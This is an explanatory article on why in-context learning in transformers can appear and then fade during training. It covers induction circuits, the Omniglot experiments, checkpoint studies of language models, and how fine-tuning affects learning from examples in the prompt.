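# Why in-context learning can fade during training, and whether repeated and copied data make it last

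## What is in-context learning, and how is it told apart from recall?

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a neural network to work out a task from examples in its input, without any change to the network. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, will usually respond in French, although nobody has retrained it to do so. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which described OpenAI's language model GPT-3, gave the ability its name. On a benchmark of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent with only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one worked example, and 71.2 per cent with more. OpenAI had not designed the training to produce this ability, and researchers mostly assumed that a model would keep it once acquired. But experiments on small models have since found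 that ICL can fade with further training, a loss that researchers call transience, and that under some conditions it never appears.

A neural network computes an output from an input using numbers called weights, which training sets. At each training step, the network makes predictions on a small batch of examples, and an algorithm computes the training loss, which is high when the network gave the right answers a low probability. The algorithm then changes every weight slightly to lower the loss. The experiments below run for hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of steps.

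A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or (as below) images and labels. It keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the sequence, and each layer updates these vectors. Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and adds a mix of information from the scored positions to the current position's vector, in proportion to their shares. A head "attends to" a token when that token receives most of the total share.

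A transformer can reach a correct prediction in two ways. With in-context learning (ICL), it takes the answer from examples in the input. With in-weights learning (IWL), it uses associations that training has stored in the weights, as when a language model completes "The capital of France is" without help from the surrounding text. It is hard to tell which of the two a language model is using, because its training text is vast and may already contain the task. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or recognised tasks from its training. The distinction is also not sharp in principle, because a network needs suitable weights to use its context at all.

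### The induction circuit

The best understood mechanism for ICL is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads in different layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that if token B followed token A earlier in the sequence, and A appears again, the circuit predicts B. After one mention of a character named Zorvan Pell, the circuit makes "Pell" likely to follow the next "Zorvan", even if the name never appeared in the training text.

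Suppose the input is a drawing of a character X, the label 24, a drawing of a character Y, the label 37, and finally a new drawing of X, whose label the network must predict. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information from there. The position of the label 24 then also holds the information that an X came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the final position compares the new drawing with the information copied to each earlier position, finds the match at the label 24, and copies the 24 forward as the prediction.

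Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the circuit needs two layers because the label 24 and the final drawing at first share nothing that a head could match, so the previous-token head has to create the link. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on reverse-engineering transformers, found that attention-only models with a single layer learn only cruder patterns, in which a particular earlier token and a particular current token together make a particular next token more likely. Training has to store each of these triples separately, whereas the induction circuit stores none and so works even for pairings that did not appear in the model's training data.

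Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, watched the circuit form in two-layer transformers. They reshuffled the labels in every sequence, which made recall useless. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for a while, the score of a model that has learned to choose one of the two labels in the context but not which one. It then jumped to 99.99 per cent, just as the induction heads formed. The trained model did nearly as well on characters it had never seen and on new pairings of labels. A plausible reason for the delay is that neither of the circuit's two heads lowers the loss without the other. The earlier head copies information about each character into the label that follows it, which doesn't help unless a later head reads that information. Muşat and colleagues proved, for a simplified transformer, that the delay grows with the square of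 the context length.

The case is weaker for large language models. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence in small attention-only models, where disabling induction heads removed much of the ICL, but mainly correlational evidence in large ones. They also measured ICL as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which differs from learning a task from a handful of examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, point to function-vector heads for learning from examples. These heads carry a summary of the task and are distinct from induction heads, though correlated with them. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found induction heads that copy whole words or concepts and work in parallel with the heads that copy single tokens. The two-head circuit therefore explains ICL well in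 the small experiments but only partly in language models.

### A test bed where both routes work

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the experiment that most later work on transience builds on. The experiment uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 different people. Each character is a class, and each drawing is an exemplar. A training sequence consists of eight exemplars, each followed by its label, and then one more exemplar, the query. The model has to predict the query's label, and the training loss depends only on that prediction.

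Earlier experiments on learning from a few examples usually reshuffled the labels in every sequence, which forces a model to use the context. Chan and colleagues instead kept each character's label the same throughout training. They also made most of the sequences bursty, meaning the context contains the query's class. In their version, that class appears three times, and so does a second class, so a model cannot succeed by repeating the most common label. A model can solve a bursty sequence either by finding the matching character in the context and copying its label, or by ignoring the context and recalling the label from training. Both methods give the same answer, so researchers cannot tell from the training loss which one the model is using.

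Researchers tell in-context learning from recall using evaluators, which are sets of test sequences on which the two strategies give different answers. Suppose character X always has the label 24 during training, character Y always has the label 37, and the query is a new drawing of X.

| Sequence | Context | Answer by ICL | Answer by IWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X with 24 and Y with 37, three times each, plus two other pairs | 24 | 24 |
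| ICL test | X with 0 and Y with 1, four times each | 0 (correct) | 24, which the scoring ignores, leaving a guess between 0 and 1 |
| IWL test | Eight other characters with their usual labels | No match to copy, so a wrong label | 24 (correct) |
| Flip test | X with 37 and Y with 24, four times each | 37 | 24 |

The ICL test counts only the model's outputs for 0 and 1, so chance is one half, and a model that picks a label from the context at random does no better than that. Chan and colleagues normally ran this test on characters left out of training, so the weights held no labels for them. When they ran it on training characters instead, scores were only slightly higher. In the IWL test, any training label could be correct, so chance is about 1 in 1,600.

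The flip test appeared later, in an appendix to *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It tests which strategy a model uses when the context conflicts with the stored label. A model scores 1 if it always follows the context and 0 if it always gives the stored label. This is the stricter measure, because a model capable of ICL may still give the stored label when the two conflict. In the 2023 experiments, models trained on 1,600 characters never scored above one half, while models trained on 12,800 characters did for a time. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) uses the flip test to identify which strategy dominates at each point in training.

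The IWL test can underestimate what a model has stored in its weights if every training sequence is bursty. The correct label is then always somewhere in the context during training, so a test sequence without it is unlike any the model was trained on, and this may lower the score even when the model has stored the answer. In 2023 Singh and colleagues put the correct label in the context next to the wrong character, and scores improved. This was an early sign of a hybrid strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), in which the model picks the label in the context that its weights associate with the query.

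### What in the data favours in-context learning

This test bed let Chan and colleagues change one property of the training data at a time. They chose properties that distinguish natural language from the balanced datasets used in most machine learning. One is burstiness, the tendency of an item to occur in clusters. A rare surname, for example, may be absent from thousands of documents and then occur thirty times in one. As the share of bursty sequences in training rose, their transformers did better on the ICL test and worse on the IWL test.

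Increasing the number of classes also strengthened ICL and weakened IWL. With 90% of sequences bursty, this happened when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and the effect grew when rotating and mirroring the drawings brought the number of classes to 12,800. The model sees each class less often when there are more classes, but this does not fully explain the effect, because IWL developed more slowly with 1,600 classes even when the number of encounters per class was equal. Giving each character several possible labels, but keeping its label fixed within a sequence, also favoured ICL.

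More variation within a class strengthened ICL, which surprised the researchers. ICL was weak when all the images in a class were identical. It grew when they added random noise to the images, and it tended to be stronger still with the full set of drawings by 20 people. The variation made recognition harder, but this hurt recall more than ICL.

Skew is a less simple matter. In a Zipfian distribution, the probability of a class falls with its rank in order of frequency:

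$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

Here $x$ is the rank, 1 for the most common class, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how steeply frequency falls with rank. At $\alpha = 0$ all classes are equally common, and at $\alpha = 3$ the top three make up 97 per cent of the data. More skew weakened ICL, but a moderate skew let the two abilities coexist, which no other setting had achieved. At an exponent of about 1, roughly the value for natural languages, the model remembered the ten most common characters and still read the labels of unfamiliar ones from the context. It never memorised the rare ones. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that ICL did not emerge at all with an exponent of 2.

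In-context learning (ICL) depended on the model's architecture as well as the data. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never scored above chance on the ICL test, although Chan and colleagues matched them to the transformer in depth and number of weights and searched widely for good training settings.

Later work has revised several of these early results. Chan and colleagues stopped training at around 500,000 steps, and in much longer runs ICL faded even in the settings that had favoured it most. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, concluded that high burstiness is not essential, because a single exact copy of the query in the context can be enough. *Contrast Matters* (2026) adds a condition that burstiness does not cover: the items in a context must also differ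 in how closely they relate to the query, or a model may learn to copy labels indiscriminately. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, still used the original test bed, with the same two tests, to compare new ways of building transformers.

### Three different failures

"The model lacks in-context learning" can describe three situations, which have different causes.

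Sometimes ICL never appears, and the score on the ICL test stays near chance throughout training. Bratulić and colleagues found that bursty sequences alone produced no ICL on three image collections harder than Omniglot: CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, which hold photographs of objects, and DTD, which holds textures. Singh and colleagues showed in 2025 that ICL can also fail to appear with Omniglot, using 1,600 characters and only five drawings of each.

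When ICL is transient, the score instead rises well above chance and then declines, while the training loss keeps falling. Testing only the finished model can't distinguish this from ICL that never appeared, and neither case can be detected from the loss alone.

In the remaining case, ICL is present but narrow. The model uses its context on the kinds of task and data it trained on, and fails on others. Whether an experiment can detect this depends on what the researchers hold back from training. The 2024 study by Singh and colleagues held back characters, which tests the matching half of the induction circuit, and separately held back pairs of labels, which tests the copying half. The standard ICL test uses new characters but familiar labels, 0 and 1, so a high score does not show that the model can handle new labels, let alone a different kind of task. A remedy for one failure may also not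 work on another. For example, a change to the data that makes ICL emerge on photographs may not make it last or work on more kinds of task and data.

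## What is the evidence that in-context learning appears and then fades?

The first hint of fading came in 2022, when Chan and colleagues noticed that some of their models used the context early in training and moved towards recall later. Those models had trained on a mixture of bursty and non-bursty sequences, which can explain the shift. A non-bursty sequence rarely has an example of the query's class in its context, so ICL cannot solve it, and the model can reduce its loss further only by storing the labels. When every sequence was bursty, the ICL score was still holding up at 500,000 steps, but the runs ended there, too early to show what happened later.

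### The founding experiment

In 2023 Singh and colleagues trained a transformer in the all-bursty setting for up to a hundred times as long. It had 12 layers and a width of 64, meaning a vector of 64 numbers at each position. It trained on 1,600 characters with 20 drawings of each, in the usual format of eight image-label pairs and a query. The longest runs lasted 50 million steps, with 32 sequences per step. The researchers ran each setting from two random starting points, or seeds.

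The score on the ICL test climbed, peaked some time after the 500,000-step mark, and then sank slowly for the rest of training. The IWL score crept upwards over the same period. Accuracy on the training sequences was 100 per cent, and the training loss kept falling. (The loss can fall even when every answer is already right, as the right answers gain probability.)

Surprisingly, the ICL score fell even though ICL alone could solve every one of these training sequences and memorising 1,600 labels brought no gain in accuracy.

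Repeated sequences cannot be the cause, because the model almost never sees the same one twice. Singh and colleagues estimated that their data allowed about 10²⁷ different sequences, and a full run covers fewer than two billion. But each of the 32,000 drawings serves as the query about 50,000 times over 50 million steps, which gives the model ample opportunity to memorize its label.

### Is the decline real?

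Singh and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between their two seeds, but two runs give little evidence of how much the height of the peak or the speed of the decline varies. In the closest replication, from 2026, Kapl and colleagues used the same images and format, again with every sequence bursty, and trained for 40 million steps with four seeds. Their ICL score also rose early and then gradually declined while the IWL score improved.

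A harder problem is that the test sequences differ from the training sequences. A model could get worse at handling the test's unfamiliar format while still using the context on training sequences. Nobody can check this directly, because ICL and IWL give the same answer on training sequences.

Singh and colleagues varied the test instead. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with others, such as 15 and 20, made little difference. They also ran the flip test, in which two training characters swap labels, on models that received their images through a ready-made encoder. The decline appeared sooner on this test than on the standard one. In the run with 12,800 characters, training ended before the standard score dropped visibly, but the flip score had already fallen from its peak.

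A falling flip score may, however, mean only that the stored label now outweighs the context, which the model can still read. This explanation also partly applies to the standard test in the 2023 experiments, which appears to have used training characters. It does not apply to the replication, because Kapl and colleagues tested ICL on ten characters that they had kept out of training. The weights held no labels for those characters, yet the score still declined. Ten characters are a small sample, but this is the best evidence that the models lost some of their ability to learn from context.

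The evidence about what replaces ICL is weaker. In the 2023 runs, the IWL score stayed low even though training accuracy was perfect, perhaps because the test underestimates recall after training on only bursty data. In 2025, Singh and colleagues studied a smaller model whose IWL score mostly stayed at chance. They concluded that the hybrid strategy, CIWL, rather than pure recall, replaces ICL.

### What postpones the fading

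Singh and colleagues then changed the model and the data, one property at a time, to see whether any setting would keep ICL.

| Change from the default | Peak of the ICL score | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers of layers | No consistent effect; lower with 18 layers than with 12 | About equally steep |
| More exemplars per class (10, 15, 20) | Higher | Steeper |
| 160 exemplars per class | Lower than with 20 | Steeper |
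| 12,800 classes | Higher | More gradual |
| Zipfian classes, exponent 1 | Much later | Gradual |
| Zipfian classes, exponent 2 | ICL never appears | Nothing to lose |
| Language-model tokens in place of drawings | Lower and sooner | Complete within a shorter run |
| Greater width | Higher | More gradual |

The most informative comparison is between two datasets of 256,000 items, one with 12,800 classes of 20 exemplars each and the other with 1,600 classes of 160 exemplars each. In-context learning (ICL) peaked higher and declined more slowly with the 12,800 classes, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Singh and colleagues suggest that ICL may benefit because each class appears less often.

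Results from skewed data partly fit this account. At a Zipf exponent of 1, most classes are rarer than in a uniform set, and in-context learning peaked much later. At an exponent of 2, a few classes dominate so heavily that recall is enough from the start.

More classes and moderate skew only postponed the fading. Of the changes Singh and colleagues tried, only a penalty on large weights appeared to remove it, and they could say this only for the length of their runs, because a slow decline might not show up in a short run. They also stopped some runs early, once the decline was clear, so those runs do not show how far the score would eventually have fallen.

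The result for depth may need revising. In the replication by Kapl and colleagues, a four-layer transformer scored about as well as a 12-layer one grown from it by duplicating layers. The grown model kept more in-context learning than a 12-layer transformer trained at full depth from the start. This suggests that shallower models lose less, at least in that comparison.

Singh and colleagues first moved beyond handwriting by testing language-model tokens. They took the vectors that represent tokens inside LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, and grouped similar ones into 3,200 classes of five. One class contained the tokens for "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Espagne". They gave each class a label and kept the sequence format unchanged. Four sizes of LLaMA, with two groupings for each, gave eight datasets, and ICL faded on all eight. With one random initialisation ICL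 never emerged, so emergence was less reliable than with handwriting.

In-context learning also faded faster on these datasets, which weakens the objection that fading happens only in extremely long training runs. The datasets had half as many items as the default set, so each item appeared more often. But only the vectors came from a language model. The network still learned to match items with labels and did not process or predict sentences.

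### Competition for space

Singh and colleagues suspected that a model loses in-context learning (ICL) as it acquires in-weights learning (IWL) because the two compete for space. Every layer updates the same vector of 64 numbers at each position, so the circuits for ICL and IWL have to share it. If this shortage of space causes the fading, ICL should fade less in wider models, and it did.

The researchers also tested whether width improves ICL even when nothing competes with it. They trained some models of different widths only on sequences like those of the ICL test, and others only on sequences like those of the IWL test, so that just one method could work in each case. Extra width consistently improved IWL but did not consistently improve ICL.

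In the original experiment, wider models kept more ICL, although one might expect them to lose it sooner if width mainly helps recall. Less competition for space would explain this. A second experiment is consistent with that explanation, since hindering storage apparently protected ICL. When Singh and colleagues penalised large weights only in the attention layers, ICL still faded. It faded less when they penalised large weights in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and which earlier research had linked to stored facts.

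The evidence for competition in both experiments comes from test scores, not from direct observation of one circuit displacing the other. Singh and colleagues called the evidence preliminary. Competition would also explain only why a model has trouble keeping both methods, not why recall replaces in-context learning.

### The same pattern in other tasks

If the fading occurred only with labelled drawings, it could be a peculiarity of that test bed. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, found it in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed limit as hours do on a clock. Each of their tasks is a rule of the form

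$$z = ax + by \mod 29$$

with its own hidden pair of numbers $a$ and $b$. The model sees examples of $x$, $y$ and $z$ and has to predict the next $z$. Suppose the context gives 4, 5, 23 and then 10, 7, 12. Only $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ fit both examples (the second sum is 41, which wraps around to 12), so for 6 and 1 the answer is 15.

He et al. trained models on some of the 841 such rules and tested them on others. Averaged over three seeds, a six-layer transformer trained on 256 rules got better at unseen rules and then worse again within 200,000 steps. With far fewer rules the model mostly memorised, and with 512 the ability lasted. A four-layer model also showed the rise and fall in some settings, but training with more rules or more examples per rule removed this pattern.

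The ability that fades here is slightly different. A model that has memorised 256 rules can no longer work out a new one, but it still reads the context to find out which memorised rule applies. Model size also seems to have a different effect. He and colleagues attribute their deepest model's return to memorising to its excess capacity, whereas extra width helped to preserve ICL on Omniglot. Depth and width are different kinds of capacity, and nobody has varied both in both tasks, so the conflict is unresolved. The arithmetic models also lost the ability to work out new rules despite strong weight decay, a standard way of keeping weights small, so weight decay does not always prevent the loss.

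*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reproduced the fading in a transformer with a single attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The model sees 30 points, each with one of five labels, and has to label one more. A labelling scheme assigns a label to each region of space, and the experiment varied the number of schemes in training. With two schemes, the model went almost straight to memorising. With 4, 8 or 16, it learned to handle new schemes and then gradually lost the ability. With 512 or 2,048, the ability was more persistent.

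This model is small enough that its weights can be inspected directly. When in-context learning peaked, the weights resembled a solution the researchers had worked out by hand for learning from the context, and by the end of training they no longer did. This is evidence of a change inside the network, which a falling test score alone cannot provide. The experiments used a modified version of the code from the 2024 induction-head study by Singh and colleagues, so they are not a fully independent replication.

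*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also found that in-context learning faded at moderate task diversity, across several kinds of task. Models trained on few tasks memorised them right away, while models trained on many often kept generalising until the end of training.

### Where the fading does not follow

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the most mixed results, in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*. They divided the Omniglot characters into a frequent group and a rare group. With every seed, in-context learning appeared and later diminished on the rare characters, but it never appeared on the frequent ones. A frequent character came up about 200 times in the first 200 steps, whereas a rare one took 100,000 steps to come up as often.

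Their explanation is that a model relies on whichever source is more accurate for a given input. Stored labels become more reliable each time the model encounters an item, while irrelevant examples in the context limit how accurate ICL can be. In their main experiments, one context in ten contained no relevant example, so recall had an advantage in the long run, as it had in the 2022 runs with non-bursty sequences. A recurrent network followed the same general pattern on a simpler artificial task with a single example in the context, which suggests that fading does not depend on attention.

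That account leaves open what happens when both methods can solve every training sequence, the case that made the 2023 result surprising. Chan, Chen and colleagues found examples of this case in which ICL persisted or coexisted with IWL, so fading is not inevitable when both methods work. The relative accuracy of the two methods does not fully determine whether ICL fades either. With very noisy Omniglot images, their transformer lost ICL even though a model restricted to recall never became more accurate than one restricted to the context.

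## Do language models trained on text lose it too?

A language model that does badly at in-context learning (ICL) may never have had the ability, or it may have lost it during pretraining or fine-tuning. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage in which developers train the pretrained model on a smaller dataset for some purpose. To tell these cases apart, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training.

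Checkpoint studies have found that some abilities fade during pretraining. None appears to show a general decline in few-shot ability, meaning how well a model does a task after a few worked examples. Fine-tuning can do more visible damage, though how much depends on the data and on which weights it changes.

### Tokens the model has never seen

The clearest loss during pretraining is in ICL on unfamiliar tokens. A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a vector learned during training. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) call ICL "structural" if it works even when a token's embedding carries no information. For example, a reader can tell from "the gluck is wug" that "gluck" is a noun without having seen the word before. To test for structural ICL, the researchers replace a token's embedding with random numbers and check whether the model can still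 do the task. They call ICL "conditional" if it works with the normal embeddings, which is what most earlier experiments measured.

They first studied the MultiBERTs, versions of Google's BERT trained from different random seeds. BERT fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input, to tell nouns from adjectives. They then applied it to sentences like "The dog is happy" with random embeddings in place of "dog" and "happy". Averaged over three seeds, accuracy rose sharply early in training and fell to chance by the end.

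With real words, the models also came to rely less on context. Anand and colleagues compared a probe on the seventh layer, which has access to context, with one on the embeddings, which don't. The seventh layer's advantage shrank to almost nothing, and faster for common words than for rare ones. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", later checkpoints increasingly treated "happy" as an adjective despite its position.

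These results have limits. A probe shows only what a simple classifier can read from a model's vectors, so the model may still hold the same information in another form. Recognising a noun from its position is also quite different from learning a new task from examples.

The researchers' other test avoids the first problem because it uses the model's own predictions. It covers checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, one of a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. The model has to complete a syllogism of the form "All X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are ...". The score is the probability of Z relative to that of Y, so guessing gives one half. When all three terms were ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving until it was nearly perfect, but when X was an unseen token, it spiked early in training and then fell below chance.

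A score below chance means that the model preferred Y, the term that followed "X are" earlier in the prompt. Simple copying by an induction head would produce the same mistake, so the model may still have been using its context, but with a cruder rule than the task required. OpenAI's older GPT-2 large scored 0.02 with an unseen token and 0.933 with ordinary letters, which is far too lopsided to come from guessing.

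This loss may rarely matter in practice, because language models split unfamiliar words into familiar pieces and so seldom receive an entirely new token. The exceptions include "glitch tokens", entries in a model's vocabulary that hardly ever occurred in its training text. Some models respond bizarrely when a user merely asks them to repeat one, and Anand and colleagues suggest that the loss of structural ICL could explain this.

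Losing structural ICL also need not mean losing the rest. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on a version of the Omniglot task with learned tokens in place of drawings. Its ability to handle random tokens disappeared in every setting where ICL had emerged, while its ability with familiar tokens generally remained. (Periodically resetting the embeddings during training prevented the loss.)

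### Other changes during pretraining

ICL appears early in pretraining, so it has plenty of time to fade. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) tracked how much better Pythia models predict tokens late in a text than tokens near its start. This advantage grew fastest between one and two billion tokens into a 300-billion-token training run.

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, looked for abilities that worsen over the rest of that training. They tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints from 4 billion tokens onwards. Accuracy clearly fell on five of the twelve tasks, and fell more in the larger models. On three others, it seemed to fall only in the largest one or two models.

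Only one of the five clear cases, Memo Trap, closely resembles a shift from context to recall. The model has to give a famous quotation a changed ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". A model that relies on memory writes "fonder" instead.

A falling score on Hindsight Neglect may even reflect more learning from context. The model sees several bets in which every sensible bet won and every foolish one lost, and then has to judge a bet whose outcome was misleading. A model that has learned from the examples that winning bets are sensible will get this wrong. Similarly, in Pattern Match Suppression, the model has to break a repeating pattern and fails by continuing it. The other two tasks are versions of TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

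The twelve tasks are also far from a random sample, because Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks on which earlier work had found that larger models did worse. Their results show that particular abilities can decline while a model improves overall, but not how common this is.

More recent work on larger models found sudden swings. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two model families with public training data. One test resembles the flip test. The prompt contains dozens of texts with reversed labels, such as a glowing film review labeled "Negative", and the model must label another text. The models repeatedly switched between following the examples and giving the usual label. On long film reviews, small models consistently gave the usual label, while large ones often followed the examples.

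The largest swing came in a test with 32 sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. The 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. When it failed, it was continuing the pattern in its context instead of doing the sum, so the swing was between two ways of using context.

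Such swings differ from transience because the ability returns. The models' scores on ten common benchmarks, measured with examples in the prompt, also stayed stable throughout pretraining. This stability is the best direct evidence against a general decline, at least in these models.

Wen and colleagues think that general-purpose circuits compete for limited capacity with cruder ones learned early on, and that recent training data determines which prevail. Singh and colleagues proposed a similar competition in small models. As evidence, Wen and colleagues continued training one checkpoint on selected data and could steer it towards either behaviour on the sums test. This shows that training data affects the model's behaviour, but not that circuits compete.

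The swings also mean that a study testing only a few checkpoints could show a decline just because it happened to catch a high point followed by a low one. This is unlikely to explain all the earlier findings, because Michaelov and Bergen saw similar declines in models of several sizes, and Anand and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4B at about 30 checkpoints.

Other low scores reflect abilities that never developed. The smaller OLMo 3 model, with 7 billion weights, scored near zero throughout pretraining on a letter-counting test in which all the examples had the same answer. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen series of checkpoints, and in eleven of them the model never reached the paper's accuracy criterion for combining rules given in the prompt.

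### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning often resembles the small experiments more than pretraining does, because it can train a model repeatedly on a narrow set of items. In an extreme case, Chan, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight facts about where people live. Four of the facts used real names and cities, and four used invented ones. Afterwards the model could recall all four real cities and two of the invented ones.

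The researchers then put a conflicting statement in the prompt, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg", and asked where Kaitlyn lives. The original model gave the city from the prompt for all eight people, but the fine-tuned model did so for only four. It gave the memorised city for two (Kingston, in Kaitlyn's case) and a new name, "Kxxh" or "Kjee", for the other two. When the prompt named a well-known city, Toronto, the fine-tuned model nearly always followed the prompt.

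This shows that memorising a fact can make a language model ignore its context. But the test used only the eight people from the fine-tuning data, so it cannot show whether the model became worse at using context in general.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows mathematically how a more general loss could happen. The paper studies a simplified transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the step that converts attention scores into shares. The model's query-key matrix determines how strongly positions influence each other, and its value matrix determines what information they pass on. The model receives examples of inputs $x_i$ and answers $y_i$ that follow a hidden rule, and must predict the answer for a new input $x$. Pretraining on many rules teaches it to infer the rule from the examples. Fine-tuning then teaches it one rule, with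 coefficients $\theta_0$, without examples in the prompt.

If fine-tuning changes both matrices, the model can reach the lowest possible error on prompts without examples. But the solution that Lee and colleagues derived no longer compares the new input with the examples. With $n$ examples in the prompt, its prediction works out as

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n+1}\left(\theta_0^\top x + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\theta_0^\top x_i + \frac{y_i}{w}\right)\right)$$

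where $w$ is any positive constant. Without examples, this is simply $\theta_0^\top x$, the right answer apart from noise. Each added example contributes a term that has nothing to do with the new input, and the division by $n+1$ dilutes the one term that does. With many examples the prediction approaches zero whatever the input, even for the rule that the model has just learned.

Freezing the query-key matrix avoids most of this damage, because the model can still match the new input with the examples. The table gives the expected squared error under each kind of fine-tuning, where $\sigma^2$ is the unavoidable noise, $s$ is the extra error from always predicting zero, and $d$ is the number of values in each input. The opposite rule has the same coefficients with their signs reversed.

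| What fine-tuning changes | Learned rule, no examples | Learned rule, many examples | Opposite rule, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $\sigma^2 + s$ | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| Both matrices | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2 + s$ | $\sigma^2 + s$ |
| Value matrix only | $\sigma^2 + \frac{2s}{d+4}$ | $\sigma^2 + \frac{s}{(d+4)^2}$ | $\sigma^2 + \frac{s}{(d+4)^2}$ |
| Value matrix only, with some prompts containing examples | $\sigma^2 + \frac{2s}{d+4}$ | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2 + \frac{4s}{(d+4)^2}$ |

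When each input has five values, changing only the value matrix removes about 78 per cent of the avoidable error on prompts without examples and adds only about 1 per cent of $s$ to the error on prompts with many examples. Including examples during fine-tuning further improves the model on the learned rule but makes it slightly worse at the opposite rule.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned it on humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with no examples in the prompts. Changing all the weights improved accuracy without examples but reduced it when the prompt included seven examples. Changing only the value matrices improved accuracy without examples by a similar amount and preserved accuracy with them. Adding examples to the fine-tuning prompts improved results on humanities questions but worsened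 them on science and mathematics. But examples in MMLU prompts mostly show the question format, so this is a weaker test of learning from context than the regression experiments.

*Contrast Matters* also found that fine-tuning four open language models with examples in the prompt had side effects. Models fine-tuned with randomly chosen examples later gained little from closely related ones. Those fine-tuned with closely related examples copied labels more often and did worse when the prompt contained no closely related examples.

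A model's attention can be a misleading check for such damage. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) measured how much the attention of Meta's Llama-2-7B changed when they shuffled the labels of the examples in a prompt, then fine-tuned the model to make this change larger. The measure rose from 0.516 to 1.413, almost its maximum of 1.414. But on a question-answering test, correct examples helped the model no more than shuffled ones, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 37.1 to 27.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The measure had risen because the model's attention settled largely on punctuation and other tokens that did not give the answer.

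The question-answering test is weak evidence of damage to ICL, because correct examples gave hardly any advantage after ordinary fine-tuning either. He and Hu also used a more sensitive test, in which the model sorted items into two classes with arbitrary labels. They compared its accuracy when the labels in the examples were correct and when they were swapped.

| Model | Advantage of correct examples, in percentage points |
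|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.6 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuned with attention weights frozen | 30.2 |
| Fine-tuned with feed-forward weights frozen | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuned with the attention reward | 35.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have weakened ICL without destroying it, though the uncertainty ranges of the first two rows overlap and most of the fine-tuning runs used a single seed. Freezing the attention weights kept nearly all of the advantage, as Lee and colleagues' analysis would suggest. But freezing the feed-forward weights also kept most of it, so changes to attention alone do not seem to explain the drop. The model with the attention reward did best on this test, which complicates He and Hu's conclusion that attention and behaviour diverge.

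Fine-tuning may also leave a model able to use its context but less likely to do so. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, can have this effect. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared models from three families before and after instruction tuning, using prompts that contradicted facts the models had learned. The tuned models were less likely to accept a brief false statement, but when a coherent passage supported the falsehood, both versions accepted it 88 to 100 per cent of the time. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) attributes such effects to the training data, which contains many requests that a model can answer without using the text the user supplies.

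### Why ordinary pretraining may spare it

Few-shot ability has survived ordinary pretraining, possibly because the data contain many rare words, the prediction task is hard, training uses weight decay, and the model makes few passes over the data. The evidence for each explanation comes mostly from small models.

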